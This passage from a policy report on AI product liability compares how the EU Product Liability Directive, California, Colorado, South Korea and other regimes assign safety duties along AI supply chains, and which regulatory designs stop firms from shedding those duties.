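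A supplier may also truly not know how customers use its product, but it can choose to stay ignorant by never asking them, which is different from asking and getting no answer. An authority could compare a supplier's claim of ignorance with what its sales staff recorded and what its support team helped customers build.

Unclear law is another plausible explanation, since some firms that claim the wrong role will simply have guessed wrong. In the survey behind the Commission's cost estimate, 75% of respondents named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% said they were unsure about the Act's scope and the applicable rules. But honest mistakes should also lead some firms to accept duties they do not owe. In the British recruitment audits, auditors reported vendors that wrongly called themselves processors but none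 that wrongly called themselves controllers. That pattern suggests self-interest, though auditors have less reason to report a firm for being too cautious.

Customers sometimes push duties back to their suppliers. A bank may refuse to buy a tool unless its vendor accepts the provider role, and the vendor may agree because the sale is worth more than the compliance costs. Microsoft took on responsibility for Anthropic's handling of customers' data when it made Anthropic its subprocessor, although it could have left customers to deal with Anthropic directly. Anyone who claims that firms always seek the role with the fewest duties has to explain such cases.

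In other fields, researchers have separated a law's effect from ordinary business reasons. In France, many labour rules begin when a firm has 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusually large number of firms stay just below that size. A similar test for the AI Act could compare vendors of recruitment tools before and after December 2027. If many vendors that sell in the EU switch to modules or add exclusions for hiring, and similar vendors that sell only elsewhere do not, the law is the most likely cause.

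## Liability that reaches the whole chain

A firm gains less from giving up a legal role if it still has to pay when its product hurts someone. Compensation law can reduce that gain by making several firms liable for the same injury and letting the injured person choose which to sue. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does this for some kinds of harm. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

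The Directive lists software as a product, which settles a long dispute under the 1985 law it replaces. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The Directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A job applicant whom a ranking tool wrongly rejects has suffered none of these, nor has a customer whose AI agent wastes her savings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves losses like hers with the customer, and that the Directive does not change this.

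Suppose a vendor builds a health chatbot on another company's general-purpose model and sells it under its own name. The chatbot tells a user to take twice the correct dose of a heart medicine. She does, and the resulting injury costs her €900,000 in care and lost earnings. The model had confused two forms of the drug, and the vendor had left out a check against a dosage table.

### Who can be liable

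Under the Directive, a firm is a manufacturer if it either develops a product or supplies it under its own name, whereas the AI Act's basic definition of a provider requires both. If an agency rebrands the vendor's chatbot, both companies are manufacturers, so the agency becomes liable and the vendor remains liable.

| Firm | When it is liable | A way out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component it chose to include | The defect probably arose after release and outside its control |
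| Component maker | Its component is defective and makes the product defective | The defect comes from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions |
| Substantial modifier | It changes a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | The defect is in a part that the change did not affect |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | An importer can show that it did not place the product on the market |
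| Fulfilment provider, which stores and ships goods | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there | An importer or representative exists |
| Distributor, and some online platforms | The injured person cannot identify a liable firm in the EU | It names one, or its own supplier, within a month |

The model in the chatbot is a component, so its developer can be liable to a user it has never dealt with. The developer can defend itself by showing that the chatbot's design caused the error, for example if the vendor instructed the model never to ask which form of the drug the user had. This defence doesn't help a developer whose model confuses the two forms by itself.

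The rule on modifiers takes its threshold from product safety law where that law has one, so disputes over what counts as a "substantial" change under the AI Act will probably recur under the Directive. But the Directive has no equivalent of the AI Act's rule that releases the first provider. A modification also counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. A vendor that invites clinics to retrain its chatbot therefore remains liable for defects that the retraining causes, however narrowly it tested the original version. It is also liable for defects caused by faulty updates, or by a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as it is able to supply them.

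A clinic that only uses the chatbot is not liable under the Directive, although national rules on medical negligence may apply. Liability under the Directive therefore still depends on whether a firm supplies a product or only uses it.

According to EUbusiness, the series of fallback firms is meant to ensure that a victim can always claim from someone within the EU. This works better for physical goods than for software such as chatbots. If a Californian vendor sells a chatbot directly through its website, there may be no importer, and no warehouse handles the product. An app store is liable only if it fails to name a responsible firm and also leads consumers to believe that it, or a trader under its control, supplies the app. The user may then have to enforce a judgment in California. The AI Act will help in some cases, because it requires providers outside the EU to appoint an EU representative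 for high-risk systems.

The vendor might also argue that it supplied information, not a defective product. According to BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical technology association, Germany's bill covered AI systems and cloud software but not the mere content of digital files, such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column gave harmful advice about putting grated horseradish on the skin. The chatbot's user could reasonably reply that a columnist wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the chatbot's software generated the wrong dose, and that the missing check was a design flaw. No court has yet ruled on this under the new Directive.

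### The open-source exclusion

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity", so a volunteer who publishes a program for reading prescriptions is not liable under it. If the vendor builds that program into its chatbot, the vendor is liable for the program's defects and cannot recover the compensation from anyone under the Directive.

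A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its hosting service is in a different position, because the Directive treats free supply in the course of business as supply. Januschewsky, an Austrian consultant who builds software, writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that even a free tool on a company's website would probably fall outside the exclusion. An open licence can remove some of a model provider's duties under the AI Act, but it does not by itself remove a company's liability for injuries.

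### Dividing a loss of €900,000

Suppose a court finds both firms liable for a user's €900,000 loss and attributes two thirds of it to the vendor and one third to the developer. If each firm owed only its own share, the user would have to collect €600,000 from the vendor and €300,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, which the Directive requires, she can collect the whole amount from either firm. The firm that pays can then seek the other firm's share from it.

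The rules produce different results when one firm is insolvent. The table assumes that an insolvent firm has no money and no insurance.

| Situation | Vendor finally pays | Developer finally pays | User's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solvent, either rule | €600,000 | €300,000 | None |
| Vendor insolvent, separate shares | Nothing | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| Vendor insolvent, joint and several | Nothing | €900,000 | None |
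| Developer insolvent, separate shares | €600,000 | Nothing | €300,000 |
| Developer insolvent, joint and several | €900,000 | Nothing | None |

If each company is liable only for its own share of the damages, the developer benefits when financially weak companies carry most of the responsibility. Under joint and several liability, the developer may have to pay an insolvent customer's share, so it has a reason to check whether a customer selling medical advice is insured.

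The developer can fairly object that it pays three times its share because somebody else failed. The usual reply is that the developer, unlike the user, chose its business partner. This is convincing if the developer negotiated with the vendor, but less so if it sells access to thousands of customers who sign up online. Such a developer might refuse all health companies, including careful ones. The rule is less harsh than it looks, because a developer whose model was not defective owes nothing.

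The Directive leaves national law to decide how firms share liability among themselves. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes tracing the choices that shaped an AI system, from its training objective and data to its deployment and later monitoring. Each firm's responsibility would depend on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. In the example, a vendor that advertised advice on heart medicines would bear more responsibility than a developer that never mentioned medicine. Hilbert concedes that the shares remain hard to settle when many firms build one system. Joint and several liability at least allows the user to be compensated before the firms settle them.

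### Contracts and recourse

No contract can limit or exclude a firm's liability to the injured person under the Directive. Even if the vendor's terms say that users rely on the chatbot at their own risk, the vendor owes her the same compensation. But a court may reduce that compensation if her own fault contributed to the injury, for instance by ignoring a clear warning from her doctor.

Contracts between firms, including liability caps, still affect who bears the final cost. The Directive's one specific provision on these contracts bars a manufacturer from recovering from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a small enterprise when it released the component and the manufacturer waived recovery by contract. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards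 these limits, so a large group cannot qualify by putting its model into a small subsidiary.

A small developer without such a waiver still owes its share, and a waiver does not stop the user from suing the developer directly. If the vendor is insolvent, the small developer could owe her the full €900,000.

### Evidence held by the firms

The user knows what the chatbot told her but not why. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court can take measures to keep them confidential.

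The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

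The presumption about safety rules connects liability to the roles in the AI Act. If a vendor wrongly denies being a high-risk provider and so skips the required tests, an injured user can prove a defect more easily. This gives the vendor a reason to comply even if no authority ever checks its role.

DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a submission from the German chambers of industry and commerce, objects that the disclosure rules conflict with basic principles of German civil procedure and force firms to keep elaborate records. That burden is real, but a vendor might instead record as little as possible, since it cannot disclose logs it never kept, and this may be worse for users. The presumption for cases of excessive difficulty helps if judges will apply it when a firm's own poor records caused the difficulty.

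Firms can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control. This defence could become important for AI developers, who often cannot predict how their models will fail. It should not cover a fault that an ordinary test would have found, such as a model mixing up two common drugs.

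### National laws at the deadline

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. According to Januschewsky, Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December.

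The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. Until Austria acts, an injured Austrian would have to rely on existing law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive where they can. Januschewsky advises software firms to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

National versions of the Directive may also differ more than it permits. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), who advise companies on product liability, report that Finland excludes the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, as the Directive allows. In their draft laws, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, a change the Directive does not expressly allow. Claimants who can choose where to sue may prefer those countries.

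Chatbots already on the market remain under the old rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring an existing product under the new rules. Like the AI Act's transitional rules, this gives vendors an incentive to describe later changes as minor.

### One firm that pays for everything

Nuclear law, by contrast, concentrates liability on the plant operator. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, the operator is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims generally cannot sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator can recover what it pays only from a supplier whose written contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who caused the damage intentionally.

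Channelling is simple for victims, who know whom to sue and need not show which component failed. It also avoids making every supplier insure against the same accident. But if the law made the chatbot's vendor alone liable for the user's €900,000 loss and the vendor were insolvent, she would receive nothing. Under joint and several liability, she could have recovered everything from the developer. Even if the vendor had €600,000 of insurance, a third of her loss would remain unpaid.

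Nuclear law therefore combines channelling with compulsory financial cover. The revised Paris Convention generally requires countries to set an operator's liability at at least €700 million, which the operator must insure or otherwise secure. In the United States, reactor owners must carry their own insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion.

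This system depends on features that AI lacks. There are few nuclear plants, and a regulator licenses each operator and can check its insurance before the reactor starts. A chatbot vendor may be two people renting a developer's model. If the law made that vendor the only liable firm, a firm's legal role would matter more than it does now, and larger companies could profit by supplying the vendor without being liable themselves. The developer would also have less reason to fix its model unless the vendor could recover damages from it.

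Channelling liability to the model developer would avoid some of these problems, because few companies build leading models and most have far more money. But the developer would then pay for a missing dosage check that only the vendor could have added. Either version would need an insurer willing to price the risk. Blycha and colleagues argue that the scale of exposure under strict liability would discourage firms from using AI agents at all unless they had a practical way to manage and insure it.

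### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, takes a much smaller step. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers every firm in the chain and would rule out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

But AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or company was at fault. A chatbot vendor can therefore blame the model's developer, but it cannot blame the model as if it were an independent person. In California, defendants at fault are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but usually owe only their own shares of compensation for pain and suffering. Firms that supplied the same defective product, however, can owe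 the whole amount.

The AI LEAD Act would go further by letting people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it does not seem to have become law. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

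As introduced, the bill would hold a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. A hospital that used the health chatbot as intended would normally avoid this liability, but one that removed the chatbot's dosage check would not. As with the EU rules, much would depend on how courts defined a substantial modification.

The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to make deployers waive their rights or to limit liability unreasonably. The EU Directive protects only the injured person from such terms and largely leaves contracts between companies alone. A small vendor that had to accept a developer's standard liability cap would therefore gain more from the American bill. Because the bill would ban only unreasonable limits, it would still leave room for caps that both companies had good reason to accept.

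### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over a firm's fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a firm's fault and an AI system's output. That could have helped the rejected job applicant, whose loss the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

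The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act sets duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation. Kokalari's argument is stronger on timing, since many of the Act's duties have not started, so nobody can yet measure what they leave uncovered.

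The Product Liability Directive is a poor fit for the July break-in at Hugging Face for three reasons: the victim was a company, the affected systems were for business use, and OpenAI was testing models it had not released. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members see the recent incidents as evidence of gaps in the law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, according to Stanciuc.

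### Losses that compensation cannot reach

Small losses spread across many people rarely lead to lawsuits. If a chatbot's poor advice costs a million users €20 each, the total is €20 million, but no one will hire a lawyer to recover €20. Collective claims can help. The Directive allows someone to sue on behalf of several injured people, but each of them must have suffered damage that the Directive covers.

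Proving that AI caused a harm is more difficult when people often suffer the same harm without AI. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 630,000 people out of 900 million. It is impossible to tell from this figure how many of them would have become ill anyway, or whether ChatGPT made any particular person worse. Disclosing a user's conversations may help in an individual case, but it cannot establish what would have happened without those conversations.

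Firms also cannot pay more in damages than they have. Suppose a developer has assets of €5 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing €50 billion of damage in a year. The expected damage is €500 million, but the developer expects to pay only €50 million, because bankruptcy limits its loss to €5 billion. If money is its only concern, it will refuse to spend €100 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk. Joint and several liability brings in other firms' assets, but a large enough disaster can exhaust those too. The Directive lets countries use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when liable firms are insolvent, but does not require them to create any.

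Even full compensation may leave the product unchanged. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensating people for harm from stopping, correcting and preventing it. The chatbot's user could receive her €900,000 while the same model keeps confusing the two drugs in other companies' products. The developer will fix the model if further claims would cost more than the repair, but a court that awards damages to one user does not normally order the developer to fix it.

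## Regulatory designs that resist the choice of role

Liability law applies only after someone has been hurt, and only to the kinds of harm it covers. Lawmakers can also write safety duties so that a firm gains little by changing its role. Six designs are meant to do this, and most come from fields where the problem arose before AI.

### Tests based on facts and control

A fact-based test gives a duty to the firm that makes the relevant decisions, whatever its contracts call it. The GDPR defines a controller this way, and British courts use a similar test in employment law. Uber's written agreements described its London drivers as independent contractors who dealt directly with passengers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that judges should not start from those agreements, because the law exists to protect people who cannot negotiate such terms. The court looked at the working relationship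 and found that Uber set the fares, monitored drivers' ratings and penalised those who declined too many trips. It concluded that the drivers were workers, entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

For a CV-ranking tool, an authority would ask who set the scoring criteria, who can change them and who can see the results across all applicants. An integrator that sells the tool as separate components, but supplies the default weights and assembly instructions, would remain responsible for it.

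Such tests are slow, however. An employment tribunal first ruled for the Uber drivers in October 2016, and the company contested the ruling for more than four years. These tests also leave honest firms unsure of their obligations until someone has examined the facts. Published factors and worked examples would help, but the firm that wants the role with lighter obligations usually holds the evidence.

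Most of the recommendations by Yew and colleagues would define more precisely the facts that determine a firm's obligations. They suggest that EU lawmakers clarify that a system stays within the AI Act even if a firm adds a human or a layer of ordinary software to it. Technical standards could specify what an open-source release must contain and how to count compute when a developer spreads training over many devices. Yew and colleagues also suggest requiring independent third parties to assess risks, because firms currently assess their own.

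Independent assessment would be the most effective measure against firms claiming false roles, because an outside assessor could compare a product with its claimed purpose before the first sale. But it requires competent assessors, and one of the Act's explanatory notes limits their use for now because certifiers have too little experience. None of these recommendations changes the obligations attached to each role, so a firm that lawfully moved into a role with lighter obligations would save as much as before.

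### Duties that stay with the developer

In aviation, the company that designs an airliner must collect reports of failures, investigate them and propose repairs for as long as it holds the design's certificate. If another company converts the airliner into a freighter, that company needs its own certificate and takes on the same duties for the conversion. The original designer remains responsible for everything the conversion did not affect.

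The AI Act has a weaker version of this. When someone modifies a general-purpose model, the original developer remains the provider of the original model. But Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that developers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duty to monitor them after release, and need not exchange information about serious incidents with the firms that build on those models.

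A lasting duty would require the developer, for as long as it supports the model, to accept and investigate fault reports, warn its other customers and offer a repair. If one integrator reported that the model misreads part-time careers, the developer would have to warn the others. A similar rule for systems would keep the vendor of a ranking tool responsible for the parts that a retailer did not change, whereas the AI Act now releases the vendor from the provider role.

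This duty could make a developer responsible for copies of its model that it cannot see. The aviation rules work because a regulator approves every major change and airlines report failures to the designer. But nobody approves a fine-tune, and someone who has downloaded a model need not tell its developer anything. The duty is fair if it covers faults already in the original model. If it covered every later misuse, developers would have good reason to stop letting others modify their models.

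### The same duty on several firms

Australia's Heavy Vehicle National Law, which applies in most of the country, places a safety duty on everyone who influences a truck's journey, including those who schedule it, pack the goods and load them. Each must do what is reasonably practicable, according to its capacity to control the risk. Nobody can transfer the duty, and a contract stating that a firm has no control does not reduce that firm's duty. If a driver speeds to meet a supermarket's impossible delivery time, the supermarket can therefore be responsible along with the haulier.

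Reed and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would also hold its suppliers accountable according to their "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". For the scoring module that gives low scores to the model's shorter summaries of part-time careers, the four criteria point to different firms:

- The integrator contributed most, because it joined the two parts, so it should test the combination.
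- The developer may know that its model drops details, so it should disclose this.
- The employer controls the daily use, so it should stop relying on the ranking when it sees the pattern.
- The integrator and the developer both have preventive capacity, since either could repair its own part.

The criteria have no fixed weights, so a firm could not work out its duties from them in advance. A regulator would have to turn them into specific tasks like these.

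Regulators can also influence suppliers indirectly, by placing requirements on their customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource IT to ensure that their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and allow inspections. Reed and colleagues note that suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. A small employer buying one ranking tool, however, has far less bargaining power than a bank.

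Meyers and colleagues start from "value-chain neutrality", the idea that regulation should not favour one way of dividing work between firms over another without a good reason, such as accountability. Under a neutral law, an integrator would gain nothing by splitting its product into modules. Meyers and colleagues accept that one firm should take the lead before release, because otherwise several firms would repeat the same checks. After release, every firm would have to ensure that it and the others had the information needed to comply and to resolve incidents. An authority or an injured user could then go to any firm in the chain.

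They add a shared database of AI incidents, modelled on the public catalogue of cybersecurity vulnerabilities and an American system for aviation safety reports. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project. Both might prefer general principles to prescribed roles, but they would gain little from a duty to share incident information.

CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recommends that information flow through direct contracts. A supplier could then avoid dealing with the provider by selling through an intermediary, unless the law required the intermediary to pass the information on.

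### A presumption about who is responsible

A presumption assigns the duty to one firm until that firm proves it belongs elsewhere. In California, a worker counts as an employee under the "ABC test" unless the hiring company proves that it does not control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to introduce a presumption of employment for people who work through digital platforms. It applies once facts indicate control, and the platform must then prove that the person is not an employee.

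The law could presume that the vendor of an AI recruitment tool is its provider. To shift that role to a retailer, the vendor would have to show that the retailer had actually changed the tool's purpose and had received enough documentation to take over. A vendor without records would remain responsible, so poor record-keeping, usually an advantage, would become a disadvantage.

Any presumption about which firm bears the duty should follow access to the relevant information, and a company's size is only a rough sign of that. A small integrator that specialises in recruitment may know far more about its tool's effects than the larger company that supplies the model. In that case, a presumption based on size alone would put the duty on the wrong firm and give the integrator less reason to be careful.

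Presumptions also attract lobbying because they work quickly. After California wrote the ABC test into statute, companies including Uber and Lyft spent about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt their drivers. Voters approved the measure in November 2020.

### One party approved in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to accept responsibility before a car can be used on the road as a self-driving car. This "authorised self-driving entity" may be the carmaker or the software developer. It must be of good repute, have sound finances and be able to keep the vehicle safe throughout its life. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. If nobody on board is meant to take over, a separate licensed operator oversees the journey.

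Reed and colleagues describe the approval as effectively a driving test for vehicles. Ministers must set safety principles designed to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The authority can fine the approved company or withdraw its authorisation, and giving false safety information can be a crime.

Firms still choose who takes the role that carries the safety obligations, but this does little harm because someone qualified must take it before the product is used. For example, a carmaker and a software developer can negotiate freely over the role, but if neither accepts it, the car cannot legally drive itself.

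Blycha and colleagues propose a related system for AI agents. A registry would tie each agent to one or more identified legal persons, and software would check the agent's authority each time it acted. This would help a shop that receives an order from an unknown agent. But the system would not show whether the registered person could pay for damage or repair the agent, as the British approval process does.

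An authority can test a car against human drivers because a car has one main function, but no single test or company could cover the thousands of uses of a general-purpose model. An approval scheme also takes time to introduce. The British government does not plan to have its full scheme running until the second half of 2027, more than three years after Parliament passed the Act, so the scheme offers no evidence yet on how well approved companies perform.

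### Duties attached to the company

Entity-based regulation applies to a company as a whole because of its size, spending or importance. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating large frontier AI developers based on a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. The company would owe duties for its security, internal testing and risk management even if it never sold a particular model. The California and New York laws on frontier developers partly take this approach by reserving their heavier duties for companies with high revenues.

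Under British financial law, the Treasury has been able since 2025 to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with serious disruption and report to regulators. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates for designation once banks depend on their models. A developer could not avoid these duties by telling banks that they alone were responsible for how they used the model.

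Company thresholds give firms a reason to split up. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, therefore forbids them to divide their services to stay below its thresholds. The AI Act's new supervision rules similarly treat companies in the same undertaking together.

Company thresholds also miss small firms that strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. They may cover harmless projects inside large companies, although a rule can limit its heaviest duties to the riskiest work. Reed and colleagues add that foreign governments may object to Britain designating their companies, and that a developer could face contradictory rules if every national regulator did the same.

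### Colorado replaces its developer and deployer law

Colorado's 2024 Act, the first comprehensive AI law passed by an American state, required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so their duties overlapped. Deployers also had to manage risks and assess the systems' impact.

The law never took full effect. Governor Jared Polis criticised its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. The start date later moved from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The AI company xAI then sued, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

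The legislature replaced the law within two weeks of the new bill's introduction, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive". The new Act is due to start on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, but keeps the two roles:

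- Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data, known limits and human review.
- Deployers must tell people that they use the technology, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, and offer corrections and, where commercially reasonable, human review.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* blocks some of the ways firms can shed safety obligations. It covers a score that is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Yew and colleagues report that Workday had proposed policies limited to AI that was a "controlling" factor, which would have excluded many such scores. The Act also voids contract terms that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own part in unlawful discrimination. An integrator therefore cannot make the employer pay for bias it built into its scores, unless the employer used the tool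 in a way the integrator did not intend and the integrator had supplied the required documents.

Other provisions give firms new ways to avoid the developer role. For example, a component maker is not a developer if another firm builds the component into a decision tool without the maker's "actual knowledge". This gives suppliers a reason not to ask what customers do with their components. The Act's definition of a material update covers effects that a developer "reasonably should know" about, and the same standard would have worked for components.

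The Act does not cover a chatbot that gives people information if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for important decisions and its use policy forbids such use. A retailer that modifies the chatbot to rank its own job applicants despite that policy has configured it for such decisions, so the exclusion no longer applies. But the vendor can rely on an exception for earlier developers whose product an unaffiliated firm has modified for a new use, and the retailer can rely on another for firms that develop a system only for internal purposes. The tool may then have a deployer but no developer, and nobody has to document it. The EU's AI Act would instead treat the retailer as the provider.

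Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and documentation duties. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for this work for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it needed 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report enforcement actions against developers and deployers separately, which should show whether one role faces more enforcement than the other.

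The department published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 that include a presumption about when software materially influences a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks the department to narrow this presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply and a cost estimate, which the department has not provided. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules.

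Colorado's retreat shows that a duty of care shared by both roles can provoke strong opposition. The state never enforced that duty, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have protected people.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, distinguishes companies that develop and supply AI from companies that use that AI to offer their own products or services. Both are "AI business operators", and both owe the main duties for high-impact AI, which includes tools that assess job applicants. They must manage risks, provide for human oversight, explain results as far as technically possible and keep records. A company therefore gains less by choosing one role over the other than it would under a law that gave the roles very different duties.

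An employer that buys a finished ranking tool and uses it only on its own applicants is a "user" under the Act, because it does not offer an AI product or service to anyone. Users have hardly any duties, so a company that can present itself as one sheds almost all of the Act's obligations.

To avoid repeated work, the government's draft decree let an integrator rely on measures the developer had already taken, unless the integrator significantly changed the product's functions. This is sensible, but it reopens the dispute over which changes are significant. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, and the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The fine alone would do little to deter a firm that saves more than that by claiming the wrong role.

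### Which design stops which move

The table assumes a well-drafted version of each design and an authority able to enforce it. "Yes" means the move no longer frees the firm from the duty, "Part" means the move still helps the firm in some cases, and "No" means the design does little against the move. The marks are judgements based on the mechanisms and examples above.

| Move | Facts and control | Lasting developer duties | Overlapping duties | Presumption | Approved party | Company duties |
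|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebranding | Yes: the logo does not decide | Part: covers the model, not the tool | Yes: maker and seller both answer | Yes: the maker must disprove its role | Yes: approval names a company | Part: only if the maker is large |
| Exclusion of uses | Yes: actual sales outweigh the terms | Yes: model duties apply to every use | Part: a supplier with no influence owes nothing | Yes: the vendor must prove the ban was real | Yes: no approved party, no lawful use | Yes: duties apply to every use |
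| Small modification | Part: effects count but are hard to measure | Part: binds the developer, not the modifier | Yes: each firm answers for its own change | No: the original vendor stays responsible | Part: the approved party may not know | No: most modifiers are too small |
| Open release | Part: the developer controls only the release | Part: it can warn but not recall | Part: many users are anonymous | Part: the developer can prove it lost control | Part: some users will ignore the rule | Yes: the licence makes no difference |
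| Market exclusion | Yes: real sales and downloads count | Part: applies once the model arrives | Part: the importing firm may answer alone | Part: the developer must prove it blocked access | Yes: no approved party, no lawful sale | Part: the company must be within reach |
| Processor label | Yes: the firm that decides on data use answers | No: concerns the model, not customers' data | Yes: both firms owe the duty | Yes: the vendor must prove it followed instructions | Part: approval may not cover data use | No: size does not show who decides |
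| Contract transfer | Part: the duty stays but the cost moves | Part: the duty stays but the cost moves | Part: the duty stays but the cost moves | Part: the duty stays but the cost moves | Part: financial checks limit the harm | Part: the duty stays but the cost moves |
| Corporate splitting | Yes: the company that directs the work answers | No: an empty subsidiary can hold the duty | Part: a parent answers only if it takes part | Yes: the parent must prove it had no say | Yes: an empty company fails the financial check | Yes: affiliates count together |

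Fact-based tests have the most "Yes" marks, but those marks depend heavily on the assumption about enforcement, because an authority has to obtain the facts. Company duties require less investigation of each product and are the only design that fully resists open release. However, they do not cover small modifiers. No design prevents firms from moving the cost by contract, so a legislature that wants to stop this needs a separate rule like Colorado's ban on certain indemnities.

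### What the designs cost

Overlapping duties can waste money. If the developer, the integrator and the employer each pay €20,000 to test for the same fault, they spend €60,000 looking for something one good test might have found. They waste less if each tests for the faults that only it can detect.

Sharing a duty can also weaken it. Suppose one firm with sole responsibility has an 80% chance of finding a dangerous fault. If three firms share the duty and each independently has a 60% chance, the chance that at least one finds it is about 94%. But if each relies on the others and its own chance falls to 30%, the combined chance is only about 66%, lower than the single firm's 80%. On these assumptions, sharing helps only if each firm has more than about a 42% chance of finding the fault. If all three use the same flawed test, sharing helps even less. Assigning each firm specific tasks, and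 making one firm responsible for checking that all of them are complete, reduces this risk.

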